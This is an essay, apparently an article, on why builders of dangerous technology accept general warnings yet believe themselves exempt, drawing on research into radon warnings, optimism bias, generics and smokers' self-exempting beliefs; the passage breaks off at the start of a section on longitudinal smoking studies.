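# Do general warnings about dangerous technology work on people who think they are exempt?

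## What a general warning is and how a listener can accept it and still feel exempt

A general warning is a statement, addressed to nobody in particular, that a kind of technology or act is dangerous, such as "Engineered viruses could start a pandemic." People who issue such warnings about a new technology usually hope to change what its builders do, meaning the people and organisations that develop it. Builders often agree with the warning and carry on. For example, the head of a laboratory might sign an open letter saying that work in her field could end in catastrophe, then continue that work. She may sincerely believe the letter and also believe that it describes other laboratories, ones that are careless or have worse motives. She would then hold an exemption belief, which is the belief that a warning is true in general but does not apply to one's own case.

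People who think a warning doesn't apply to them are sometimes right. Someone who lives on a hill can safely ignore a flood warning for the valley. But someone building a dangerous technology can't tell from a general warning whether she is exempt, and she will feel just as sure if she is wrong as if she is right.

### From hearing a warning to acting on it

Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The Social Psychology of Public Response to Warnings of a Nuclear Power Plant Accident*, reviewed research on hazards including floods, tornadoes and toxic chemicals, and described one sequence of responses to warnings for all of them. People hear the warning, understand it, believe it, personalise it, decide what to do and then do it. To personalise a warning is to work out what the danger means for oneself, which Mileti and Peek treat as a separate step from belief. For example, a resident can be certain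 that a reactor is leaking but still feel safe because they are sure the wind is blowing the other way.

Research on other hazards has produced similar chains. In a review of workplace warnings, Conzola and Wogalter (2001) follow a message from its source to a receiver, who must notice it, keep attending to it, understand it, reconcile it with existing beliefs and be motivated to comply. *The Precaution Adoption Process Model* (Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock, 2008) instead sorts people into seven stages: unaware of the hazard, aware but unengaged, undecided, decided against acting, decided in favour, acting, and keeping the precaution up. For a builder, the chain has five steps: hearing the warning, believing it, applying it to herself, forming an intention and acting on it.

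Suppose, as an invented example, that a warning goes out to 1,000 builders. Ninety percent hear it, 80 percent of those believe it, 20 percent of the believers apply it to their own work, and half of those decide to change course and do so. The number of builders falls to 900, then 720, then 144, then 72, so 7.2 percent of the audience change course. Convincing everyone who hears the warning would raise that only to 9 percent, while raising self-application alone from 20 to 60 percent would raise it to 21.6 percent. Because the rates multiply, the lowest one, here self-application, offers the most room for improvement. Perfect hearing alone would yield 8 percent, perfect follow-through 14.4 percent and perfect self-application 36 percent.

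This calculation assumes that builders who apply the warning to themselves because of a campaign are as likely to act as those who did so unprompted, but they may well be less likely. If only one in ten of the 288 newcomers acts, the total falls from 21.6 percent to about 10 percent, barely more than getting every builder to believe the warning would have achieved.

Surveys on home radon testing provide figures on both points. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from the soil into houses and causes lung cancer, and homeowners can test for it with a cheap kit. Weinstein and colleagues report a 1986 survey in a high-risk region where half the respondents said they had never thought about testing their own homes. All of them knew what radon was, and most had answered more than half of the questions on a knowledge test correctly, but they had not considered that the hazard might be in their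 own basement. Weinstein and Sandman (1992), in *A Model of the Precaution Adoption Process*, compared surveys from roughly the same part of New Jersey and found that the share who had never thought about testing dropped from 50 percent in 1986 to 14 percent in 1988–1989.

Weinstein, Sandman and colleagues (1998), in *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change*, then ran an experiment in Columbus, Ohio, where between 64 and 75 percent of homes exceeded the government's suggested limit. Among the homeowners who passed the initial screening:

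- 3.8 percent had never heard of radon
- 20.6 percent had never thought about testing
- 20.4 percent were undecided
- 18.1 percent had decided against testing
- 7.9 percent had decided to test
- 29.2 percent had already tested

Nearly everybody had heard of the hazard, in other words, and well over half had neither tested nor decided to.

The experimenters made two five-minute videos. One used pictures of local houses and testimony from a local homeowner to argue that the viewer's own home was likely to have a problem. The other explained how to buy and use a test kit, and came with an order form. They assigned 1,897 people, all either undecided or already planning to test, to receive one video, both or neither. The video about risk did relatively more to make undecided people decide to test, while the video about kits did relatively more to make those who had already decided order one. This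 is good evidence that the obstacles to deciding differ from the obstacles to ordering. It also supports the pessimistic version of the arithmetic above, since convincing people that they are at risk helps them decide to test, but they still have to act on that decision.

Weinstein and Sandman describe a less encouraging result from an experiment in New Jersey with 647 people in a high-risk area who had not tested their homes for radon. The experimenters phoned half of them and sent each a personal letter, explaining that radon was a particular problem locally and that there was a serious chance their own homes had high levels. The other half received a call and a letter that thanked them and promised general information. Everyone got an order form for a test. Fifteen percent ordered one, and the warning made no difference. One possible reason is that people warned about their area can still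 think their own house is an exception.

Builders are probably harder to persuade than these homeowners. The Columbus experiment excluded people who had already decided against testing, because the experimenters thought a brief message would probably not change their minds. A builder who has signed an open letter is more like that excluded group than like the undecided, because she knows the subject and has settled on a course. Weinstein and colleagues write that people who have made up their minds can be quite well informed, and that they resist persuasion more than people who have formed no opinion. The same chapter suggests that media messages have most of their effect early, by persuading people that they ought to have a view, and much less once people are deciding what that view is.

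### Why the grammar leaves room for exceptions

"This technology is dangerous" is what linguists call a generic, like "tigers are striped" and "nicotine is highly addictive". A generic expresses a generalisation without indicating how many cases it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives the example of someone asking how many ravens are black. An answer can use "all", "some" or "most", but "ravens are black" doesn't answer the question.

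A generic can be true even if it holds for only a very small proportion of the group. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females do. The philosopher Leslie points out that people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" when about one percent of ticks carry it, and reject "books are paperbacks" when more than eighty percent of books are. In *Generics and the Structure of the Mind* (2007), she notes that even "tigers are striped" cannot mean that all tigers have stripes, since it can be true when some have none.

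Her psychological explanation is that people judge generics partly by the type of property involved. *Do Ducks Lay Eggs* condenses the account into a three-part test, applied in order. "Ks are F" counts as true if F is characteristic of the kind, as laying eggs is of ducks. If not, it counts as true if some Ks are F and F is especially striking, often because it is horrific. Otherwise, it counts as true only if most Ks are F.

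Danger is a striking property, so a few bad cases are enough to make a warning true. In experiments by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people learned what share of an unfamiliar animal kind had some property. They were often willing to assert the generic when the share was 50, 30 or even 10 percent, particularly if the property was dangerous or characteristic of the kind. A builder who agrees that her technology is dangerous has therefore agreed to something that could be true if one project in ten, or one in a hundred, ended badly, which implies nothing about her own project.

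Other wordings would make it harder for her to consider herself exempt. "All projects of this kind are dangerous" implies that hers is dangerous. "Any project of this kind is dangerous" also implies this, and it invites her to check a particular case, most readily her own. "Most projects of this kind are dangerous" doesn't imply that hers is, but she needs some reason to think it is one of the exceptions.

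A single harmless project makes a warning about "all" or "any" projects false. Anyone collecting signatures from a whole field will therefore be drawn to the generic, which more people can honestly sign. Listeners also sometimes treat a strict wording as a generic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which adults tended to accept "all ducks lay eggs" while knowing that male ducks do not. In other studies it cites, people who had read a sentence with a quantifier often remembered it as a generic, but people who had read a generic did not show the reverse error.

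How little a listener concedes by accepting a generic can be put in numbers. Tessler and Goodman (2019), whose model the same entry describes, treat "Ks are F" as true when the share p of Ks that are F exceeds some threshold that neither speaker nor listener knows. On hearing the sentence, the listener multiplies the prior probability of each value of p by the chance that the threshold lies below it. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, that chance is simply p, which gives

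updated probability of p ∝ prior probability of p × p

A hypothetical listener thinks that 95 percent of technologies are low-risk, with one project in 1,000 ending in disaster, and that the other 5 percent are risky, with one project in 20 ending in disaster. She hears "this technology is dangerous" and believes it, so her confidence that this technology is one of the risky ones rises from 5 percent to about 72 percent. Her estimate of the chance that any given project ends in disaster rises from about 0.3 percent to just under 4 percent, which means she accepts the warning and still expects about 96 projects in 100 to turn out fine.

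Although the grammar of a generic statement allows exceptions, there is strong evidence that listeners tend by default to apply the statement to individual cases. When experimenters gave people only a generic statement about an unfamiliar animal and asked how many members of the kind had the property, the estimates often reached 100 percent. The tendency is weaker for familiar kinds. People know that about as many ducks are female as lay eggs, yet when Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg (2012) told them that Quacky was a duck, they were more willing to agree that Quacky lays eggs than that Quacky is female.

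Familiarity is a plausible source of the feeling of exemption. People's estimates can be more realistic when they already know the kind of thing being described, and nobody knows a project better than the people running it. The experiments tested animals, not technologies, but if the finding carries over, the same warning could alarm the public more than intended and builders less.

Some warnings are about a technology as a whole rather than individual projects. "Dinosaurs are extinct" is true of the kind, since no single dinosaur can be extinct. A warning that a technology is dangerous may work the same way if the danger comes from many projects racing one another or from their combined effects. In that case, a builder who replies that her own project is safe has not addressed the warning.

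### Three kinds of exemption belief

The simplest exemption belief is "I will not be harmed". A homeowner holds this belief when he accepts that his town has a radon problem but assumes that his own house does not. FEMA, the American federal disaster agency, describes the underlying tendency, optimism bias, as thinking that "disasters happen to other people".

A builder is more likely to believe that her project will not harm others than that she herself is safe. She is judging the quality of her work, and may think that her containment is better, her staff are more careful, or her purpose is defensive.

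Or she may believe "my abstaining would change nothing, because others will build it". She can believe this and still admit that her project is as dangerous as anybody's, since the belief is only about what her stopping would change. If ten laboratories each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18.3 percent. That chance falls to about 16.6 percent if one laboratory closes and nobody replaces it, but stays the same if an equally risky newcomer takes its place, as the builder expects. Some founders of AI companies have gone further and treated the danger as a reason to build.

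Most of the psychological evidence concerns the belief that I will not be harmed. Builders of dangerous technology mostly hold the other two beliefs, which limits what we can infer about them from radon and similar hazards. A homeowner who tests for radon protects himself, and he can find out whether he was an exception with a kit that costs about twenty dollars. A builder who stops bears the loss herself while strangers get most of the benefit, and there is no similar kit she can buy to find out whether her project is the safe one.

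The beliefs also block different steps. A builder who thinks her project is harmless never applies the warning to herself, while one who thinks abstaining is futile may fully apply it to herself and still not intend to act on it. A campaign to get people to apply the warning to themselves would then have no effect on her, even though it was the most productive campaign in the invented example.

### General and targeted warnings

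Emergency planners try to leave people as little room as possible to think they are exempt. PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* advises issuers to specify the exact area at risk, so that people can tell whether the message is relevant to them. Mileti and Peek recommend naming the streets that bound the danger zone and telling people outside it that they are safe and why. They write that when a message is vague, people define the hazard differently and act on their own definitions. Someone could take even "evacuate" to mean going out to the front yard.

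Vague warnings sometimes make people more cautious than they were advised to be. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than ten times as many people evacuated as the authorities had advised to leave, and 83 percent of the evacuees gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. But leaving home for a few days is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a research programme or a company, so a builder in doubt has a strong incentive to carry on.

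A warning about a technology can't be targeted by location, but it can still be a targeted warning if it specifies an intent, an expected effect or a particular actor. Its writers could warn against building the technology for certain purposes, such as gaining power over others, or against any project expected to cause harm, whatever its purpose. They could also name the companies, laboratories or people whose work they consider dangerous.

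## Why people rate a danger as serious for others and small for themselves

A societal risk judgement is a view about how serious a danger is for people in general, while a personal risk judgement is a view about how likely it is to harm oneself. Tyler and Cook (1984) proposed that media reports change societal judgements but have little effect on personal ones, and called this the impersonal impact hypothesis. The hypothesis could explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether the media affect people's sense of risk at all, since those who asked about society would get different answers from those who asked about personal danger. In three studies, Tyler and Cook found that the two kinds of judgement were distinct and that media reports mainly influenced societal ones.

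In research on crime, too, hearing about the experiences of friends, relatives and neighbours changed people's estimates of their own risk and the precautions they took. Mass media reports didn't, and neither did a national campaign urging Americans to "take a bite out of crime". Coleman (1993) later found that the media had some effect on judgements of personal risk, so media reports probably have a weaker effect than accounts from people we know.

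A general warning, like a news report, leaves people to work out what the danger means for them. If builders react as Tyler and Cook's participants did, a warning could convince a field that its technology is dangerous without changing any builder's estimate of the risk from her own project. Surveys and open letters wouldn't reveal this, since they usually cover only the risk to society. The crime research suggests that an accident at a friend's laboratory might affect builders' estimates more, although those studies didn't involve people building technology.

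Davison (1983) described the third-person effect, in which people think that the mass media influence others more than themselves, and then act on that belief. For example, someone might want to ban a film because he thinks it would corrupt other people but is sure it could never corrupt him. Unlike the impersonal impact hypothesis, which is about how messages change people's judgements, the third-person effect is about how people think messages change them.

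People can also think a message influences them more than it influences others, if being influenced reflects well on them. *Analyzing the Existence and Relation of Optimistic Bias and First-Person Perception* (Rogers, Wallner and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of schoolchildren who thought cigarette advertisements influenced other people more than themselves, but anti-smoking messages influenced themselves more than other people. Taking a warning about one's own technology seriously also reflects well on a person, so a builder might overestimate how much a warning has changed her, and count being moved by it as having responded.

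### How researchers measure optimism bias

*Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?* (Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, 2001) describes two ways to measure optimism bias, the tendency to judge one's own risk lower than the evidence supports. With the direct method, researchers ask people to compare their risk with that of the average person of their age and sex, on a scale that might run from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). With the indirect method, people estimate the two risks separately, and researchers subtract one from the other. A student who gives herself a 10 percent chance of divorce and the average student a 30 percent chance would have an optimism score of 20 percentage points.

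The student may have good reasons to expect a stable marriage, so this score doesn't show that she is wrong. Researchers therefore usually look for bias in groups. The risks of a group's members must average out to the group's average risk, so if the members rate their own risks, on average, as lower than that, some of them seem to be mistaken.

In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. Overall, the students rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Both differences were statistically significant (p < .001).

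Weinstein's second study suggests that people are optimistic about themselves partly because they think about their own advantages without considering that others have advantages too. He had students list the factors that affected their own chances, then showed the lists to other students. Those who read the lists were less optimistic about themselves, though the bias didn't disappear. By analogy, a laboratory head who can list her own safety measures may never have seen a rival's list.

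### What makes the bias larger or smaller

People are more optimistic about dangers they think they can control. Shepperd, Helweg-Larsen and Ortega (2003), in *Are Comparative Risk Judgments Consistent Across Time and Events?*, cite a study by McKenna (1993) in which people thought they were more likely to have a car accident as a passenger than as the driver. Someone who builds a dangerous technology is like the driver, because she chose the staff and wrote the procedures. She does have some control, but not over people who copy or steal her work.

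A vague comparison also makes other people seem to be at greater risk. *A group size effect on personal risk judgments* describes two experiments in which college students (56 in one and 33 in the other) judged the heart attack risk of a company's typical employee and of each individual employee. The students generally rated the typical employee's risk higher than the individuals'. The experiments were small, but they suggest that a builder who compares her project with "the industry" will feel safer than one who compares it with five particular laboratories.

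Experience of a disaster tends to reduce the bias. Shepperd and colleagues report that tornado victims are less optimistic than other people about their risk of being in another tornado. They also reanalysed a survey of Los Angeles students that began a week after the 1994 Northridge earthquake and continued for up to 19 weeks. In all eight rounds, the students showed no optimism about earthquake injuries but were optimistic about nine other events, including heart attacks, muggings and floods. The later results are less reliable because the number of students fell from 100 in the first round to 24 in the last. Rogers and colleagues cite research in which optimism about earthquakes returned after several months.

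An accident with one technology may do little to change how builders of another see their own risk. Nobody has direct experience of a harm that has never happened. Builders may also wait years to find out whether they were right to feel safe. Shepperd and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants estimated their risk of a serious medical condition. They were less optimistic when they expected their test results within moments than when they expected them at a later date.

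People can be optimistic about their own chances even when they compare themselves with others who take the same risk. Sunbathers, for example, think they are less likely than other sunbathers to get skin cancer. This comparison is the closest to a builder's, since she compares herself with other people who build the same thing.

People can rate their own risk as lower than other people's because they underestimate their own or because they overestimate everyone else's. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd report that studies comparing people's estimates with their actual risks tend to find more of the second error. Their review also suggests that perceived control and past experience mainly affect how people estimate their own risk, while the person they compare themselves with mainly affects how they estimate other people's.

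Suppose a builder knows her own laboratory well but underestimates how careful her rivals are. Learning that they are as careful as she is would remove her bias, but it wouldn't make her think her own project was more dangerous, so it would give her no new reason to stop. It might still weaken the argument some people make that they must build a technology before someone worse does, because their estimate of the others may be too harsh.

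Rogers and colleagues tested whether the bias extends to harm that doesn't fall on the person judging it. They surveyed 479 people in 12 German cities about a moth that damages horse chestnut trees but poses no direct threat to people. Respondents rated the problem as less serious in their own neighbourhood than elsewhere, though the difference was smaller among those who lived in affected areas. Some respondents were right, because the researchers chose some cities with little damage. The researchers also asked about trees near respondents' homes, not about damage they might cause, so the study is only weak evidence about builders.

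### How unbiased people can look optimistic

Harris and Hahn (2011) showed that people with no bias can produce results that look like optimism. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) explains three ways this can happen.

The first is that most people really can be safer than average. Imagine 100 people, of whom 90 have a 2 percent risk of some accident and 10 have a 32 percent risk. The average risk is

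(90 × 2% + 10 × 32%) / 100 = 5%

so 90 of the 100 people are right to say that they are at below-average risk. If they could state the exact difference, the answers would balance, because 90 answers of −3 percentage points cancel out 10 answers of +27. But a scale from −3 to +3 doesn't leave the high-risk people enough room. Suppose the 90 safer people choose −1, for slightly below average, and the 10 others choose +3, the highest answer available. The mean is then

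(90 × −1 + 10 × 3) / 100 = −0.6

A researcher would record this as optimism, although nobody has made a mistake. The 10 high-risk people would have to answer +9 to bring the mean to zero.

Harris and colleagues make the same point with lung cancer, which about 6 percent of people in Britain get. Even if everyone knew whether they would get it and answered as above, the mean would be −0.76. They also cite a study that found greater apparent optimism on a scale from −4 to +4 than on one from −100 to +100, which suggests the problem affects real surveys.

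The second problem is that small samples tend to contain too few high-risk people. If one person in ten in a large population is at high risk, a random sample of 20 will contain two high-risk people on average. It will contain fewer than two about 39 percent of the time and more than two only about 32 percent. Most studies use larger samples, which reduces the imbalance, but it increases again for rarer events.

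The third problem concerns the base rate, which is how often something is true in the whole group. People tend to overestimate the base rates of rare events, partly because their guesses can be far too high but can't go below zero. Suppose that 5 percent of people will get a disease and everyone thinks the figure is 10 percent. A warning sign, such as a family history, appears in 80 percent of those who will get the disease and 20 percent of those who won't. People who reason correctly from the mistaken base rate will estimate their own risk as

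with the sign: (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 31%

without the sign: (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 2.7%

Because the disease is rarer than people think, only 23 percent of them have the sign, and their estimates of their own risk average about 9.2 percent. This is nearly twice the true figure, so they are too pessimistic about themselves. They still look optimistic, because 9.2 percent is lower than the 10 percent they would give for the average person. Asking people to estimate their own risk and the average person's risk separately would solve the problem with the −3 to +3 scale, but not this one.

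These effects arise only when people have some information that sets them apart from the average. Non-smokers, for example, are right to think that their risk of lung cancer is below average. The more control people have over a danger, the more their real risks can differ, which makes the findings about control harder to interpret.

To distinguish wishful thinking from statistical effects, Harris and colleagues looked at rare good events. If people are thinking wishfully, they should rate themselves more likely than average to marry a millionaire. If statistical effects explain their ratings, they should rate themselves less likely than average, because hardly anyone marries a millionaire. The researchers asked 102 female students at Cardiff University to compare their chances of experiencing 40 events with the average student's, on a scale from −5 to +5. The students also estimated how many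 women in 100 would experience each event.

| Event | Mean comparison with the average student | Estimated number in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Own their own home | +1.28 | 72 |
| Break a bone | +0.38 | 48 |
| Lung cancer | −1.21 | 13 |
| Starting salary above £40,000 | −1.38 | 13 |
| Marry a millionaire | −1.52 | 4 |
| Contract AIDS | −1.75 | 3 |

The students rated their own chances of bad events as below average (mean −0.32), which is the usual result, but they did the same for good events (mean −0.46). The estimated frequency of an event explained 58 percent of the variation between events, while its desirability explained none on its own. Four further studies also found no sign of wishful thinking after controlling for the statistical effects. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones.

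The students could still have been making a mistake unrelated to wishful thinking. Kruger and Burrus (2004) argue that people who compare themselves with the average person think mostly about their own chances and too little about the other person's. When an event is rare, they notice that it is unlikely to happen to them but forget that this is true of other people too. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that this would produce the same pattern as in the Cardiff study. A builder could make this mistake about a rare catastrophe without wanting to flatter herself.

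The statistical objection also changes what we can conclude from Tyler and Cook. Suppose that the 100 people in the earlier example are laboratories, 90 with a 2 percent chance of causing an accident and 10 with a 32 percent chance, and that a warning correctly convinces everyone that the average risk is 8 percent instead of 5. If the average is higher only because the 10 worst laboratories are worse than anyone thought, at 62 percent each, then the other 90 should leave their own estimates at 2 percent. But if the technology itself is more dangerous, and every laboratory's risk is 1.6 times as high, the safer laboratories should raise their estimates to 3.2 percent. Builders can't tell which of these is true from a warning that gives only the average. A builder who changes her societal judgement and not her personal one may have reasoned well or badly, depending on why the average went up.

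Even builders who are right that they are safer than average may add a lot to the total danger. In the original example, the average risk is 5 percent, so we should expect five accidents among the 100 laboratories. The 90 safer laboratories account for 1.8 of those, or 36 percent.

### How much of the bias survives

Shepperd, Klein and colleagues (2013), in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, replied that the criticisms mainly apply to one way of measuring the bias, comparative optimism in groups, and that the statistical objection is less serious than it seems even there. Comparative optimism means that people's expectations are too good in relation to other people's. Absolute optimism means that their expectations are better than what will actually happen. Researchers can look for either in individuals or in groups.

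Their reply defends part of the theory, but researchers have usually tested the part that Harris and Hahn criticized. To show that a particular person is too optimistic, a researcher needs to know that person's real risk, and Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd found only a few studies that compared people's estimates with their real risk. Those studies suggested that people overestimate other people's risk more than they underestimate their own. Some individual errors are hard to explain away, such as those of smokers who think they are less likely than non-smokers to die from smoking. But the evidence that people in general underestimate their own risk is weaker than the number of studies suggests.

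Recent research hasn't settled the question. *Anyone but Me*, a 2022 paper on the COVID-19 pandemic, found that people thought they were less likely to become infected than a random person similar to themselves. Men showed this tendency more strongly than women. The paper extends the evidence of optimism to a real and widespread threat, but it compares average answers about oneself and others, so it is open to the same objection.

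In other studies, people typically estimate their own risk of some event, learn how common it is and then estimate their risk again. Several of these studies found that people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news. If builders did this too, they would learn more readily from reassuring evidence about their technology than from warnings.

Critics reply that it isn't always clear what counts as good news. Suppose a woman thinks the average person's risk is 40 percent and hers is 20 percent, because she takes precautions. She then learns that the average is 30 percent. An experimenter who compares that figure with her 20 percent estimate for herself will classify it as bad news. But she has learned that the event is rarer than she thought, so she has no reason to raise her own estimate and might sensibly lower it. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that she had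 ignored bad news. Defenders of the theory have run further tests and say the bias remains, but the dispute continues.

### Attempts to correct the bias

The bias may come from wishful thinking or from forgetting about other people's advantages. Weinstein and Klein (2002) tried to reduce it by changing how they presented information about risk factors. In the four studies they report in *Resistance of Personal Risk Perceptions to Debiasing Interventions*, a chapter first published as an article in 1995, no approach reliably reduced the bias, and some versions of the material made it worse.

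A list of risk factors may fail to change how people rate their own risk because they interpret the factors in their own favour. A woman with a family history of heart disease, for example, may count any amount of exercise as protection, so the list would also show her things she can claim to be doing right. Someone building a dangerous technology could read a list of safety practices the same way, noticing the ones her laboratory follows and paying less attention to the rest.

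Weinstein and Klein also report that a few earlier researchers increased preventive action by telling people how susceptible they were. Others couldn't change people's perceptions of their risk, or changed them too little to affect behaviour much. The New Jersey letters were similarly ineffective, as homeowners warned about radon bought no more test kits than those sent a polite thank-you.

Weinstein's original study offers the one more hopeful result: students became less optimistic after reading about other students' advantages. This is a promising way to correct how people compare themselves with others. But learning how careful her rivals were would only improve a builder's opinion of them. If all the laboratories in a field are equally careful and equally dangerous, the field has a problem even if none of them is biased.

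### Why builders trust their own projects, motives and judgement

Research on people's confidence in their own work is closer to a builder's situation than studies of illness and accidents are. In a survey by Cross (1977), 94 percent of college professors said that their work was above average. As with the 100 laboratories, this is possible if "average" means the mean and a few terrible professors drag it down. But most people probably mean something closer to the median, and no more than half of the professors can be above that.

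Entrepreneurs resemble builders more closely, since they have committed to a risky project they control. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 new business owners. Eighty-one percent put their chances of success at seven in ten or better, and 33 percent put them at ten in ten. They were also optimistic about similar businesses, but less so.

This result is hard to explain as owners knowing something about themselves that outsiders didn't. If they had, the well-prepared owners should have been more confident than the poorly prepared ones, but Cooper and colleagues found the two groups about equally optimistic. An investor could therefore learn little from an owner's confidence about whether the owner was ready. If the same is true of dangerous technologies, careful and careless builders will be about equally sure that their projects are safe.

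Some of these owners may not have believed their own forecasts. Simmons and Massey (2012) point out that people may make optimistic predictions about things they control in order to motivate themselves. A founder who says she is certain to succeed might privately accept worse odds, as might a laboratory director who assures her staff that nothing will go wrong. But Simmons and Massey's experiment suggests that some optimism is sincere, because American football fans still tended to pick their favourite team when offered as much as $50 for correctly predicting a game. Football fans can't improve their team's chances by believing in it, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much founders believe what they say about their own companies.

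Judging whether a business will succeed is also different from judging whether a technology is safe. An entrepreneur who misjudges her chances loses her own money and her investors', and usually finds out within a few years. Builders who think their technology is safe for the public may be judging their motives as much as their skill.

Tappin and McKay (2017) asked people to rate themselves and the average person on moral traits, such as honesty, and on traits related to ability or sociability. People know more about themselves than about the average person, so they can reasonably give different ratings. Tappin and McKay tried to separate this reasonable difference from the unjustified part. Nearly everyone rated their own moral qualities higher than they could justify, and they inflated these ratings more than those for the other traits.

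This makes good intentions a poor reason to think oneself exempt. A builder who thinks a technology is dangerous mainly in the hands of greedy or power-hungry people will almost certainly conclude that she isn't one of them, but so will nearly everyone else, including the people she is worried about. However, the participants in this study rated personality traits on a questionnaire, and a builder's record is better evidence of her motives than a questionnaire.

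She might try to solve the problem by learning about these biases and checking herself for them. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) found that people think they are less biased than others, a tendency they called the bias blind spot. In three surveys, people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their seminar classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves as better than average read a description of how that bias could have affected them, but still insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective. In another study, people took a test and judged whether it was a good one. They considered other people's self-serving explanations of their results biased, but not their own equally self-serving ones.

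Telling builders about optimism bias may have the same weakness as warning them about the technology. "People underestimate the risks of their own projects" is also a general warning, and a builder can agree with it while assuming it applies to other people.

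## Whether exemption beliefs cause inaction or excuse it

Correcting exemption beliefs will change what builders do only if those beliefs are part of the reason they carry on. A builder might instead carry on for money or out of curiosity, and come to think of her project as an exception because that makes her decision easier to live with. If someone talked her out of the belief, she would still have her reasons and could find another excuse.

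The psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains how a belief that one is exempt could start as an excuse for inaction. People feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and they relieve the discomfort by changing whichever is easier to change. For a smoker who knows that cigarettes kill, it is easier to decide that smoking does little harm to people who exercise than to quit.

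Smoking is the best case for studying whether exemption beliefs cause inaction or excuse it, because so many smokers accept the warning but keep smoking. Many of them later quit, and some start again, so researchers can see whether the belief or the behaviour changes first.

### What smokers tell themselves

Chapman, Wong and Smith (1993), in *Self-exempting beliefs about smoking and health*, surveyed smokers and ex-smokers in western Sydney. They found that 27.9 percent of the smokers agreed that smokers were more likely than non-smokers to get five smoking-related diseases, compared with 42.1 percent of the ex-smokers. They concluded that people give up their excuses as they quit. A single survey can't show whether giving up an excuse helped some people quit, whether others quit first and then no longer needed it, or whether some ex-smokers had never believed the excuses at all.

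Eleven years later, Oakes, Chapman and colleagues (2004), in *Bulletproof skeptics in life's jungle*, asked 802 Australian adults (685 smokers and 117 recent quitters) about 18 common beliefs of this kind. By then, Australia had been running intensive anti-smoking programmes for about 20 years. The beliefs fell into four classes, shown below with examples from Jenkins, Greenhalgh and Ford (2023), *What we know about how smokers are persuaded to attempt to quit*, a review for Cancer Council Victoria.

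| Class | Example | What the smoker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Bulletproof | Healthy food and regular exercise can overcome the harms of smoking | That the danger applies to him |
| Skeptic | Lots of doctors and nurses smoke, so it can't be that harmful | That smoking is very dangerous |
| Jungle | "Everything causes cancer these days" | That smoking is unusually dangerous |
| Worth it | A shorter life with cigarettes is better than a longer one without them | That the danger is a good enough reason to stop |

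Researchers who study smoking often call all four classes "self-exempting", but only the bulletproof beliefs are exemption beliefs in the sense used so far. A skeptic doubts the warning itself, while someone who thinks smoking is worth it may believe the warning, accept that it fully applies to him, and keep smoking.

People who build dangerous technology can argue in the same four ways. They can say that their own laboratory's containment is excellent, that the danger is speculative, that every technology has risks, or that a cure for cancer would justify the risks.

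People who held any of the four kinds of belief were less likely to be moving towards quitting, but "worth it" beliefs were especially strong predictors of having no plans to quit. These beliefs may keep people smoking, or people who love smoking may both call it worthwhile and intend to continue. *Self-Exempting Beliefs and Intention to Quit Smoking*, a survey of 354 disadvantaged Australian smokers, shows how hard these explanations are to separate. All four kinds of belief were related to intention to quit before the researchers adjusted for how heavily people smoked, how much they enjoyed it and how happy they were to be smokers. After the adjustment, only skeptic beliefs were related to intention, with each extra point on the skeptic scale associated with 33 percent lower odds of intending to quit. But people think cigarettes are worth the risk largely because they enjoy them, so the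 adjustment may have removed a real effect of "worth it" beliefs as well as a spurious one.

### Whether smokers think they are safer than other smokers

Earlier studies got different results depending on how they asked smokers to compare their own risk with the average smoker's. Smokers who filled in a questionnaire by themselves generally rated their own risk as lower. Most studies in which an interviewer asked, by telephone or face to face, found no such optimism. Smokers may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they are safer than other smokers, because the interviewer could ask them to defend the claim.

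A 2003 national telephone survey of 6,369 Americans, including 1,245 current smokers, avoided this problem by not asking smokers to compare themselves with others. Interviewers asked a random half of the smokers how likely the average smoker was to develop lung cancer, and asked the other half how likely they were to develop it themselves. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), the average answer was 3.77 for the average smoker and 3.17 for oneself. The smokers still showed the usual optimism about their own risk.

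The survey also compared smokers' beliefs with actual disease rates, which few studies of optimism bias do. Fifty-five percent of smokers thought their risk of lung cancer was at most twice a non-smoker's, but even light smokers have about nine times the risk. Real risk climbs steeply with the number of cigarettes smoked a day, but smokers' estimates of their own risk hardly rose (a correlation of 0.09). Many of the answers were probably vague impressions, since smokers rated their risk of getting any cancer slightly lower than their risk of getting lung cancer, even though lung cancer is a cancer.

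However, smokers also underestimated the average smoker's risk, so their mistake was partly about smoking itself. A man who thinks that cigarettes only double the risk of lung cancer, and that he is a typical smoker, has misunderstood how serious the warning is, but he doesn't believe he is exempt from it.

Among smokers who didn't plan to quit, 57.3 percent thought their risk was the same as a non-smoker's or only a little higher, compared with 22.8 percent of those who did plan to. The survey was a single round of interviews, so it can't show whether low estimates discouraged smokers from quitting or whether smokers who didn't want to quit adopted low estimates because they were reassuring.

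### Which beliefs predict an attempt to quit

To find out whether the belief or the inaction comes first, researchers need to measure people's beliefs and then check their behavior later. In *Do risk-minimizing beliefs about smoking inhibit quitting?*, Borland, Yong and colleagues (2009) used interviews with 13,324 smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. They looked at what each smoker believed in one round of the survey and whether that smoker had tried to quit by the next.

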